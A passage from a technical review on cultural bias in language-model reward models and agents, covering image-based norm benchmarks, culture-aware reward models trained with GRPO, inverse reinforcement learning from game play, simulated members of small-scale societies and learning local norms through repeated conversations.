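A direct test would have people from two societies judge the same agent on the same tasks. The corridor robot would suit this test because researchers could run it in a country where people keep left, first with the original prompt and then with a corrected one. The test could also separate cultural mismatch from plain error if the agent's behaviour pleased people in one society and annoyed those in the other.

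The main worry about language-model rewards concerns agents that learn from a language model's score, but most of the agents in this section did not learn this way. The exceptions are the game agents with modified rewards and the version of GALAD with an added penalty. Changing the corridor robot's prompt would change its behaviour immediately, whereas an agent that has learned from a skewed reward would need retraining.

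### Recognising customs in images

There is more evidence on whether the models behind such agents could judge behaviour correctly in different countries. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in each pair show similar scenes but differ in a detail that matters locally. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives someone a plate of either four fish or three. Giving four is offensive because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death, while three has no special meaning.

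The prompt names the country, and the model must classify the behaviour in a single image as meaningful, offensive or neutral there. A model gets credit only if it classifies both images in a pair correctly, which random guessing would achieve 11% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 25%, followed by Qwen2.5 VL 7B with 23%.

Accuracy was lowest for countries in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. It was higher for Western Europe and South America, particularly Argentina and Brazil, so wealth alone does not explain the pattern. A reward from such a model would be less reliable for a robot in Kenya or Indonesia than for one in France, even if the prompt named the country.

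The models failed partly because they misread the images. When Yerukola and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions, Gemini's score rose to 41% and GPT-5.2's from 23% to 45%. But GPT-5.2 was still wrong about more than half of the pairs, so better cameras or image recognition would not be enough unless the models also knew the custom and applied it.

The three models that the researchers examined most closely were much worse at recognising offensive behaviour than meaningful behaviour. They scored 14 to 54 for offensive images and 58 to 67 for meaningful ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A robot rewarded by such a model could therefore insult someone without being penalised. The result seems to conflict with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models judge differences between societies best for vulgar behaviour. But the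 two studies may be measuring different kinds of knowledge, since the number of fish on a plate is offensive because of its symbolism, not because it is vulgar.

Image generators produced or altered 93% of the test's images, and the three models did worse on the real photographs than on the others. The researchers also kept only pairs on which most of the local annotators agreed. A robot would encounter messier scenes and more disputed norms than the test includes.

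Training can reduce the gaps. Yerukola and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 64,000 generated images with explanations of what they showed and why it mattered. Its score rose from 15% to 28%, higher than Gemini's. The score improved most in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, by 15 to 25 percentage points, but fell by 11.5 points for Argentina.

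## Training with general and with culture-specific reward models

The most direct way to find out whether a reward's cultural errors affect a policy's behaviour is to train the same policy with different rewards and compare the results. Several teams have done this since 2025, though with language models that write advice, not with robots.

### Best-of-N selection and GRPO

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without changing the policy. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the response with the highest score. So the method can only pick from what the language model already writes. If one in ten of its responses recommends a bow, a set of 16 will include at least one that does about 81% of the time. If only one in a thousand does, a set of 16 will include one less than 2% of the time, so how the reward model scores bows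 will hardly matter.

GRPO does change the policy. It compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight. More exactly, it converts the score R of each response i into an advantage, A, using the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far the policy can move in one update.

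*Think Natively* (2025) notes that training takes much less computation when the baseline comes from the group of sampled responses, because developers no longer need a second network to estimate it.

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. If the gaps between the scores were ten times smaller, the advantages would be the same, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A reward model that understates every difference between answers by the same factor therefore does no harm in this version of GRPO, as long as it ranks them correctly. But if the answers differ only in some trivial point of style, training reinforces that difference as strongly as it would an important one.

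### A benchmark for cultural judgement

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test covering ten cultures, labelled by language, and four domains: everyday knowledge, values, safety, and idioms. Each of its 8,576 items has a question and four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing would score 25%. Strong language models wrote the right responses using a reference text about the culture. To produce the wrong ones, the researchers gave models a reference that did not match the question.

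The best model, a large prompted judge from the Qwen family, averaged 76.5%. Prompted judges took seven of the top ten places, and the best trained reward model came fifth with 73.0%. Models did best on safety and worst on values.

| Language | Best prompted judge | Best trained reward model | Share of questions about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4% | 78.1% | 24% |
| Chinese | 81.4% | 74.9% | 24% |
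| Thai | 79.8% | 73.6% | 24% |
| Vietnamese | 78.4% | 69.9% | 24% |
| Japanese | 78.1% | 76.6% | 24% |
| Russian | 78.0% | 71.5% | 24% |
| Korean | 76.4% | 74.0% | 24% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 69.2% | 39% |
| English | 71.5% | 75.9% | 39% |
| Arabic | 69.9% | 67.6% | 39% |

Nine of the ten leading models scored highest in German, and the other scored highest in English. For all seven prompted judges in the top ten, English was among the three lowest-scoring languages. The mix of questions may explain much of this pattern, so it may not be strong evidence against a bias towards English-speaking cultures. English, Spanish and Arabic have the largest share of questions about values, the hardest domain, and the best judge did worst in those three languages.

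A high CARB score in German means that a reward model can recognise the right answer to a question about German culture. Unlike the audits that found secular and self-expression values in reward models, CARB does not show whose values a model favours when no answer is right or wrong.

#### Scores and trained policies

To test whether CARB predicts how a reward model affects a policy, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train the same small version of Llama with each of 17 reward models. The penalty for moving away from the starting model corresponds roughly to an optimisation pressure β of 20, which is within the usual range. They then tested the resulting policies on regional exam questions, everyday cultural knowledge and open-ended requests, and GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers.

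The reward models' CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in how well the policies did. Scores on the translated benchmark of Gureja and colleagues, which tests general skills in many languages, accounted for less than 10%. In a separate test with 20 reward models and best-of-16 selection, CARB was again the better predictor.

This is good evidence that a reward model's cultural mistakes carry over to the policy it trains. But the 17 reward models also differed in their base models and training data, so something else associated with a high CARB score could have helped the policies. The tests also mostly measure cultural knowledge, and a policy that knows more about Thailand may still recommend another country's manners.

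### Surface cues

A reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested for this by altering answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. One change replaced the custom in the answer with a different one, which should affect the score. The others removed an explicit mention of the culture, translated the answer or reworded it, which should affect the score little.

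Of the ten reward models tested, the best three reacted strongly to the change of custom and weakly to the other changes. The other seven showed the opposite pattern. A policy trained with one of those seven could get a higher reward for mentioning Japan than for describing the Japanese custom correctly. Translation is a debatable example of a superficial change, since someone who asks a question in Arabic may well prefer an answer in Arabic.

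The researchers' remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a judge to write down criteria for a culturally suitable answer before it compares two responses. The judge is itself the policy here, and GRPO trains it with a reward in two parts. It gets 1 point for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for criteria that make the correct verdict more probable:

$$\text{bonus} = \log P(\text{correct verdict} \mid \text{criteria}) - \log P(\text{correct verdict} \mid \text{no criteria})$$

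On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this training raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 62.6% to 78.8% and that of a larger one from 71.4% to 84.3%. Superficial changes also had less effect on the trained judges. But when the researchers retrained a rival method on comparable data, it reached 75.5% with an equally small model, so most of the improvement probably came from the data. The researchers tested the new judges only on benchmarks and did not use them to train a policy.

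### A reward model for unstated customs

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for situations that call for a particular custom without stating it, since people seldom say which custom they expect others to follow. They took 1,636 norms from three existing datasets, covering 19 cultures, and had GPT-5.5 write up to three situations for each norm. In one, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell present, and the appropriate response is to open it in front of them.

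GPT-5.5 also checked the situations. In one role, it tried to answer the question without seeing the norm. In another, it checked whether the answer fitted the norm and whether the text gave the norm away. The researchers revised or discarded situations that failed, and used 222 of the remaining 4,192 as a test called NormCompass.

For the training data, the researchers collected answers to the questions from various language models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the norm, scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers turned these scores into preference pairs and fitted two small reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward models' input contains the name of the culture, the situation and the answer, but not the norm.

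GPT-5.6 Sol also grades the answers on NormCompass. Its scores agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as theirs agreed with each other (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.71), so it is a reasonable grader. But a policy could raise its score on this test partly by learning quirks in how this model grades.

*CultureForest* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test, although the two research teams overlap. Each of its open-ended questions involves three norms, and a small classifier judges whether the answer follows, ignores or violates each one. An answer gains 1 point for each norm it follows, and loses half a point for each it ignores and 1 point for each it violates. Norms that people may sometimes break count for half as much, and final scores range from −100 to 100.

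#### Picking the best of 16 answers

Randomly chosen answers from six language models scored an average of 56.9 on CultureForest. When the larger CRISP reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the score rose to 60.2. Seven general reward models, some of them far larger, all did worse than random choice, with scores between 54.5 and 56.2.

All seven general models also did worse when they chose from 16 answers than from eight. The differences are small, but random errors in a reward model should not consistently make its picks worse when it has more answers to choose from. On NormCompass, the same models matched or beat random choice.

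#### Training with GRPO

Yuan and colleagues then trained three policies with each of several rewards, using eight answers per question and the same main settings. The general reward came from a Skywork model with 4 billion parameters. CuSiR is another reward designed with culture in mind, which they rebuilt for the comparison. The table shows each policy's score on NormCompass and then on CultureForest.

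| Reward used in training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 3.27 / 56.2 | 3.71 / 60.1 | 2.29 / 39.9 |
| General (Skywork) | 3.52 / 24.0 | 3.60 / 29.4 | 2.77 / 31.9 |
| CuSiR | 3.08 / 24.5 | 3.59 / 26.1 | 2.16 / 21.0 |
| CRISP | 3.69 / 57.6 | 3.95 / 60.1 | 3.02 / 51.8 |
| CRISP with a check on reasons | 3.86 / 60.3 | 4.01 / 58.8 | 3.09 / 53.7 |

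Training with the general reward improved Qwen3-4B on NormCompass but progressively lowered its CultureForest score, by more than half in total. In best-of-16 selection, the same reward model had lowered scores by only about 1.6 points, although the answers came from other language models. GRPO can do more damage than selection because each update changes what the policy writes next, and training ran for 880 steps.

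CRISP's reward avoided the collapse. On CultureForest it barely improved the two Qwen policies, while the DeepSeek model gained almost 12 points. Some of that gain came from fewer badly formatted answers, and among valid answers alone it was about 9 points. On CulShield, a yes-or-no test of cultural facts, CRISP's reward raised the scores of all three policies, by 7.1 points for Qwen3-4B and by about 4.5 points for the other two.

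The check on reasons is a second reward, from a model that is given the correct norm and estimates whether the policy's explanation relies on it. Adding this reward raised the NormCompass score of all three policies. On CultureForest, Qwen3-8B's score rose slightly among valid answers, but its overall score fell, again because of a formatting problem.

CRISP's reward helped most where the original policy's explanation had missed the norm. Scores in those cases rose from 2.29 to 3.17. Where the original explanation had clearly identified the norm, scores fell from 4.77 to 4.44. Chance may account for part of both changes, since the researchers examined one answer per situation, and an unusually good or bad answer is often followed by a more ordinary one.

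### Why the scores collapsed

The results for CuSiR make it less likely that the general reward's effect came from Western norms displacing local ones. CuSiR combines three scores from a small Llama judge, for culture, social sense and politeness, and the judge is given the correct norm when it scores culture. Policies trained with this reward did about as badly as those trained with the general one, or worse. The social and politeness scores did not use the norm, so they could still have been skewed, but giving the judge the correct norm for the culture score was clearly not enough to prevent the collapse.

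Badly formatted answers do not explain the drop either, since Qwen3-4B's score still fell from 56.7 to 24.3 with the general reward among valid answers alone. The policy had also kept its knowledge, because its CulShield score rose from 73% to 77%.

Under CultureForest's scoring, the policy's fall from 56 to 24 could have happened in two ways. In the benchmark's own tests, models rarely violated norms and mostly lost points by ignoring them. If violations stayed rare here, the share of norms the policy followed dropped from about 71% to 49%, and the policy would have learned to give inoffensive advice that leaves out local detail. If it instead ignored as many norms as before, it must have started to violate about 16% of them.

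A further test by Yuan and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. They compared three answers to each of 71 situations: one that followed the norm, a vague one, and a polite one that did the opposite. General reward models often preferred the appropriate answer to the vague one, but preferred it to the polite opposite much less reliably. For the German farewell present, the models favoured thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. Americans commonly open presents in front of the giver too, so this mistake does not look like an American habit.

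GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the polite opposites and selected the 71 situations, and this may favour a reward model trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels. The researchers do not report how many norms the trained policies ignored and how many they violated, so neither explanation is established.

Scores for each country would be the best test of a cultural skew. If the model had learned Western manners from the general reward, its scores should have fallen more for Saudi Arabia or Vietnam than for the United States or the Netherlands, all of which are in the data. The published results are averages over all the cultures, so they can't show whether this happened.

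### Rewards for particular countries

*ACE-Align* (2026) measures how well a model matches the values of people in 14 countries and uses GRPO as one of its comparison methods. In one of its settings, GRPO raised the score for Ethiopia from 74.1 to 85.2, for Nigeria from 77.0 to 85.8 and for Egypt from 72.9 to 81.2. The score for the United States barely changed, from 84.3 to 84.8, while Mexico's fell from 82.9 to 79.5. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow gaps between countries as well as widen them, but the average can rise even when one country's score falls.

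In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for nine cultures and a single model for all of them, and report better results than other methods in both cases. Their system groups answers from the World Values Survey into general norms, finds the norm that fits each prompt, and uses a reward model to score how well the response conforms to it. The source of each norm is visible, so someone from the culture could correct the norm. However, a norm drawn from a whole country's answers reflects little of the differences within that country.

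#### Learning from disagreement

A developer could also start from a general reward model and adjust it for each country. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using ratings from the PRISM dataset. For each country, they mainly kept pairs on which people there disagreed with the general model, since these should show what is distinctive about the country. They then gave each pair a weight:

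$$W = \min\left(e^{\,[r(y_+) - r(y_-)]/T},\; 1\right)$$

Here y₊ is the response that the person preferred, y₋ is the one they rejected, r is the general model's score, and T controls how quickly the weight falls. When T is 1, a pair's weight is 0.37 if the general model scores the rejected response one point higher, and 0.05 if three points higher. The strongest disagreements therefore count least, and Oh and colleagues argue that these are more likely to be errors or extreme views.

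Giving less weight to the pairs on which people's ratings differ most from the general model is sensible when the difference comes from careless clicks, but risky when it comes from customs. If the general model strongly favours handshakes, the ratings of people who prefer a bow will have almost no influence. Halving every weight would be harmless because it would affect all pairs equally.

The gains were modest. The general model agreed with people's choices 58.6% of the time on average, ordinary further training on each country's ratings raised this to 62.1%, and the best version of the new method reached 63.4%. With a newer and larger reward model, the three figures were 62.6%, 62.9% and 63.0%. Keeping only the disagreements, without the weights, reduced the first model's accuracy to 46.9%, so the ratings that agree with the general model matter too.

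Where people disagreed with the general model, the best version of the new method matched their preferences only 29% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training. Oh and colleagues do not think a higher figure is necessarily better, because it could mean that the model had learned extreme opinions. All the conversations were in English, including those from Chile and Mexico, and the researchers did not use the new reward models to train a policy.

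### From written advice to action

These experiments show that the choice of reward can make a language model's advice more or less suitable for a particular culture, even when the policy, questions and training method stay the same. But advice is easier to judge than action. The prompt in CRISP names the culture and describes the situation, and the policy only has to say what someone should do. A household robot greeting a guest has to work out who the guest is and what is happening before it can act. In the simulated household and street scenes described earlier, language models often failed to follow a norm even when the prompt stated it.

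GRPO also suits text better than physical action, because a language model can answer the same question eight times, but a robot can greet a guest for the first time only once. The robot would have to practise in a simulation, where the guests' reactions might have their own cultural skew, or compare greetings to different guests. If it compared different guests, GRPO would no longer cancel the error of a reward model that scores every interaction with some guests lower.

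*CulSTAR* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained assistants for conversations of many turns, which are closer to the work of an agent. The assistants keep notes on a user's culture and decide at each turn whether to answer, ask a question or look something up. GRPO used separate rewards for three stages instead of one score for the final answer. The stages were the response (including the choice of tools and updates to the notes), the assistant's check of its own answer, and any revision. Part of each reward came from a language-model judge and part from comparison with reference data.

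The training used single turns from short conversations, but the assistants also improved in conversations of up to 20 turns. A version based on Llama respected the relevant cultural requirements 75% of the time, up from 58% for the original model, and directly contradicted them 7% of the time, down from 12%. These gains come from the whole system, including its notes and lookup tools, not only from the rewards. Mistakes still accumulated, and the trained assistant got through five relevant turns without breaking a given requirement only 53% of the time, compared with 22% before.

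## Experiments in learning local norms

A household robot could also learn from the people around it how to greet guests. It might watch how they greet each other, read about their customs, or try a greeting and see how people respond. Researchers have tested a version of each approach, but so far only in games and simulated conversations.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If people in a town bow to every older guest, the method should find a reward that favours doing so. A robot that trains on this reward should then bow to older guests it has never met.

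Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does the potential-based shaping described earlier. Practical methods therefore need a further criterion for choosing between rewards.

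Behaviour also reveals little about motives. Someone who bows may want to show respect, avoid gossip or please a parent who is watching. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the related criticism that a single reward discards the hierarchy among a person's values. A robot that has learned only "bowing is good" can't tell what to do when those motives call for different actions.

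An early study applied the method to cultural differences in the Ultimatum Game. Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014), in *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*, scored each possible choice as a weighted sum of several concerns, such as the player's own gain, the other player's gain and the smaller of the two shares:

$$\text{value}(\text{choice}) = \sum_j w_j\,V_j(\text{choice})$$

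Weights set by hand from a published model of cultural dimensions did not always give realistic results. Inverse reinforcement learning found weights that matched the behaviour of players from four cultures better than random weights or pure self-interest did. A culture's own weights also usually worked better than those of another culture.

Nouri and colleagues concluded that cultures differ in their goals and not only in their conventions. The distinction between goals and conventions matters when an agent moves to a new place. For example, British drivers keep left because other drivers do, not because they value the left side of the road. A robot that mistook this convention for a goal would also keep left in France, where drivers keep right.

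### Sharing onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether an agent could learn a group's generosity by observation. They recruited 300 US residents online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player had one minute to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A chef in the neighbouring kitchen had to walk further for onions and kept asking for help. Players could leave an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time away from their own soups. The players did not know that the other chef was a computer program.

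In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but sharing varied much more within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, respectively. Based on these figures, group membership accounted for only about 4% of the variation between players.

The researchers then learned a separate reward from each group's play. They used 2,958 recordings, each of which began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. About 16% ended on the bridge. A small neural network turned 18 numbers that described the game, such as the chef's position and whether the other chef had an onion, into a reward. The program trained a policy on this reward, compared how often the policy and the people reached each state s, and corrected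 the reward accordingly:

$$\text{change in } r(s) \;\propto\; \mu_{\text{people}}(s) - \mu_{\text{policy}}(s)$$

Here μ is the expected number of visits to a state. If people leave onions on the bridge more often than the policy does, the reward for an onion on the bridge goes up. The program repeats these steps to bring the policy's behaviour closer to people's.

For comparison, the researchers also learned rewards from only the deliveries to the bridge (always sharing) and only the deliveries to the pot (never sharing). On a scale where never sharing gives a weight of 0 and always sharing gives 1, the reward for the other chef having an onion was 0.08 for the White group and 0.27 for the Latino group. The reward for onions in the player's own pot was 1 for both. The Latino group's weight for sharing was more than three times the White group's, but its members shared only 1.7 times as many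 onions per soup, so the ratio of two learned weights can exaggerate how differently two groups behave.

#### New kitchens and a donation game

A reward should be more useful than a record of actions because it can apply to new situations. Oliveira and colleagues first tested this with six new kitchen layouts that made helping easier or harder. In every layout, the reward learned from the Latino group favoured sharing over cooking more strongly than the reward learned from the White group did.

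The second test was a donation game. At each step, the agent could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent, while both had to pay unpredictable expenses. The agent earned 1 point whenever it had money and lost 1 when its balance reached zero. It also earned 0.27 or 0.08 points whenever the other agent had money, depending on which group's reward it used. The agent with the Latino group's reward donated more often.

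This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it may seem, because the researchers decided by hand that "the other chef has an onion" corresponds to "the other agent has money", and copied the weight across. The two agents differed only in how much they gained from the other's having money, so the one with more to gain would be expected to give more. A stronger test would also have the participants play the donation game, to see whether the groups differ there. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this test, and cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when researchers presented it as a local gift-giving tradition.

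#### From a sample to a culture

In an announcement from the University of Washington (2025), senior author Rajesh Rao suggests that a company could fine-tune its model on a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. The company would first have to decide whose behaviour represents the culture. The study's Latino group included anyone with ancestors from Latin America, and all of them lived in the United States and used an online recruitment platform. Their average behaviour may not be a good guide to people in Lima, or to Latino people in general.

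The groups also differed in their share of men, which was 48% in the Latino group and 22% in the White group. The researchers note that gender influenced behaviour in the game. Some of the apparent cultural difference could therefore come from gender.

Recent experience also affected how much players shared. In the second round, players moved to the harder kitchen, and a program in the easier one helped half of them. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than they had in the first, while the others did not. By then, the difference between the Latino and White groups was no longer statistically significant. The researchers trained their agents only on the first round, so the agents learned how two samples behaved when they first met a stranger, in a game with no money at stake.

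### Simulated members of small-scale societies

Observing people is slow and expensive, especially in remote places. González Bonorino and colleagues instead built simulated players from written accounts of six societies. For each society, a program searched Google for its characteristics, collected text from the results and selected the most relevant passages. GPT-4 turned these into a profile covering subjects such as kinship, values and the economy. GPT-3.5, instructed to answer as a representative member of the society, then played economic games.

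For the Ultimatum Game, the researchers asked the model 100 times about each offer from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The table compares its answers with field results from the five societies where people have played the game. The simulated averages weight each offer by how often the model agreed to make it.

| Society | Average offer, people | Average offer, simulation | All offers refused, people | Equal splits refused, simulation |
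|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 5% | 43% |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 24% | 17% |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | 4% | 46% |
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 0% | 39% |

People's average offers ranged over 22 percentage points, but the simulated averages ranged over only about four. The simulated players also refused offers far too often. No Aché or Tsimane responder refused an offer in the field, yet their simulated counterparts turned down about 40% of equal splits. The format may explain part of the mismatch, because a real proposer makes one offer, while a simulated proposer answers yes or no to eleven possible offers.

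The researchers describe the results as qualitatively similar to people's behaviour, and some patterns do match. The simulated Hadza refused low offers more often than the other four groups in the table, as the real Hadza did. But only the difference from the Machiguenga was statistically significant.

González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the frequent refusals could reflect recent changes in these societies, such as closer ties to markets. A simpler possible explanation is that the profiles moved the model only part of the way from its default behaviour. Without a profile, it refused almost every offer of half the money or less. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones might follow a profile more closely.

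#### Ideals and published results

A profile can also describe a society's ideals better than its conduct. In one answer, the simulated Hadza player refused 60% of the money because it would violate Hadza egalitarianism to take more than the proposer. When real Hadza divided money and the recipient could not refuse, their most common offers were between nothing and 10%. The researchers acknowledge that most of their sources, which included Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, came from WEIRD writers. They propose using songs and stories from the societies themselves.

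The field results are public, so even a good match would not prove that a profile had captured a culture. The poor match suggests that the model did not repeat the published figures. If it had, the simulated Machiguenga would have offered about a quarter of the money and accepted nearly every offer. The model could still have picked up a general description, such as the Hadza's reputation for refusing low offers.

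The Yanomami of the Amazon are a cleaner test, because the researchers found no record of anyone playing these games with them. The simulated Yanomami player agreed to only 73 of 1,100 possible offers, which the researchers interpret as close to pure self-interest. But a selfish proposer would want to offer very little, and the model never agreed to offer nothing and agreed to offer 10% only five times in 100, so it seems to have said no to almost everything. The researchers say the ideal test would be to simulate an unstudied group before doing fieldwork there, which they did not do.

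### Learning from repeated encounters

Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, studied whether a language model could work out local norms through conversation. They created 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, using norms from existing collections. One model plays a local person. A different model, the learner, has a goal, such as making a request at a business dinner, but no cultural identity or other persona. The local person should grant the request only if the learner follows the relevant norms, and must not explain them.

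After each participant has taken up to four turns, a judge gives the learner a social reputation score. The score is 1 for following all the norms, 0 for following only some, and −1 for any violation. The learner's weights do not change, so any improvement between conversations has to come from its notes.

Liu and colleagues compared the learner's default behaviour with three other methods:

- **Reasoning:** the learner thinks about the situation and likely norms before each turn, but keeps no notes between conversations.
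- **Turn-by-turn memory:** at each turn, it updates its notes on what the other person believes and wants.
- **Reflective memory:** after each conversation, it reviews the transcript and the change in its score, then writes down general norms for later use.

The table shows average scores for six small models on 50 scenarios per culture. The scores with memory are averages over the second and third passes through the scenarios.

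| Learner | Default | Reasoning | Turn-by-turn memory | Reflective memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Reflective memory improved every model by 0.10 to 0.22 points. Turn-by-turn memory helped the Gemma and Qwen models but made both Llama models worse. The researchers suggest that frequent updates amplify noise, since a single reply is weak evidence of a norm.

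Every model did best in New Zealand, the only English-speaking country in the test, and most did worst in China or Japan. Reflective memory reduced this gap for the best learner, raising its score from −0.05 to 0.23 in Japan and from 0.33 to 0.51 in New Zealand. When the conversations were in the local languages of the other four countries, its average rose from 0.12 to 0.33.

#### Transfer to new scenarios

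These gains came partly from repeating the same scenarios, and the first notes each learner retrieved always came from the scenario it was about to repeat. Liu and colleagues therefore gave two learners their existing notes in scenarios they had not seen. Scores rose by 0.12 for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.21 and 0.18 on the repeated scenarios. A gain of 0.12 is equivalent to turning six violations in every 100 conversations into full compliance. Qwen3-8B did not improve on the new scenarios set in Saudi Arabia.

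Another experiment made it harder for the learner to rely on what it already knew about a culture by reversing 15 norms, such as replacing respect for seniors with respect for children, and hiding the other person's identity. Reflective memory raised Gemma4-E4B's score from −0.42 to −0.03. The test was small and the score remained slightly negative, but the improvement suggests that the learner can pick up a norm that contradicts its human prior.

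#### A judge that knows the answer

The judge's prompt contains a checklist of the norms for the scenario. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can benefit from a good signal, but doesn't show whether one would be available in practice. Even with the checklist, the choice of judge mattered. Human evaluators accepted 92% of the scores from the judge the researchers chose but only 73% of those from another model, in separate samples of 60 conversations.

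A household robot's judge would usually have no checklist. If the judge wrongly approved of a handshake, a robot with reflective memory would record "offer guests your hand" and repeat the mistake with similar guests. The guests' reactions could provide a better signal, but a polite guest may shake the robot's hand without showing discomfort.

The scenarios are also artificial. People from the five cultures checked 100 of them and found 96% plausible and 90% free of stereotypes. Most of the problems were in the portrayal of Japanese women. In 8% of a sample of successful conversations, the simulated local person gave away a norm.

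One advantage of notes is that people can read and correct them. An earlier method by Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) fine-tuned a model on simulated conversations, so what the model learned is stored in its weights, where mistakes are much harder to find.

### Who decides what the norm is

The three approaches need different data and leave the decision about what counts as a norm to different people.

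| Approach | Data in the experiment | Who decides what the norm is |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 2,958 recordings from 300 players | The players, within limits that researchers set |
| Simulated members | Web pages about each society | The pages' writers, mostly outsiders |
| Repeated interaction | 150 scored conversations per culture | The compilers of the norm collections, through the judge |

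Inverse reinforcement learning gives local people the most direct influence because it uses what they do. But the researchers chose the participants, the groups and the 18 numbers that describe the game. None of those numbers recorded whether the other chef had just asked for help, so the reward could not directly distinguish answering a request from helping without being asked.

Web profiles need no new data from local people, so they are easy to produce, but nobody from the society has to approve them. The conversations seem to need little data only because other people had already collected and written down the norms. CRISP, the culture-specific reward model described earlier, depends on similar collections.

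### Disagreement within a society

All three experiments reduce each group to one standard. If half of a group always shares and the other half never does, a single reward for the group describes neither half. The 100 repetitions in the simulated societies capture randomness in the model's answers, not differences between people. Each scenario in the conversations has one checklist, even though people from the same country may disagree about it.

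Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning several rewards for one society. Their method groups people by their choices instead of by ethnicity or nationality. Each group g has its own reward:

$$r_g(s,a) = \sum_i w_{g,i}\,R_i(s,a)$$

Here R_i measures how well an action fits a value, such as respect or warmth, and w is the importance the group gives to that value. Suppose a bow scores 1 for respect and 0 for warmth, while a hug scores the reverse. A group that gives respect a weight of 0.7 and warmth 0.3 prefers the bow, and a group with those weights swapped prefers the hug. The robot can learn a separate policy for each group. Dividing people into more groups fits individuals better, but the groups may differ so little that the extra ones are pointless.

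The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. This may hold within a profession such as medicine, the researchers' example. It is less likely to hold for manners, because one person may find a hug warm and another intrusive. The method also takes a lot of work from each person, who has to compare behaviours overall and then again for each value. So far, the researchers have tested it only on simulated societies.

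### Harmful norms

A system that learns whatever people do can also learn their prejudices. The 2023 preprint of the onion study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, proposed that an AI agent should acquire the "moral, ethical, and cultural codes" of its community. The published version acknowledges that these codes may include stereotypes and discrimination, and suggests filtering the agent's observations and actions. But someone has to choose the filter, and using a language model to do the filtering could reintroduce the model's own default standards.

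Learning from reputation carries the same risk, because the learner adapts to whatever the judge rewards. One of the reversed norms in Liu and colleagues' experiment was that customers should be rude. Web profiles may leave out a harmful custom or present it as a tradition, depending on who wrote the sources.

An average that looks harmless can still disadvantage someone. In the onion game, the agents learned from the players with the easier kitchen, and the chef with the longer walk had no say in how much help would be fair. Similarly, a robot that follows the norms of the people it observes may serve them well at the expense of people who had no part in setting those norms.

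## Whether "human-like" means like one part of humanity

Behaviour can be human-like because some person would do it, because it is typical of people in general, or because the people it affects find it acceptable. Researchers seldom say which meaning they intend when they call a reward or an agent human-like, even though cultural skew matters much more for some meanings than for others.

### Possible, typical and acceptable behaviour

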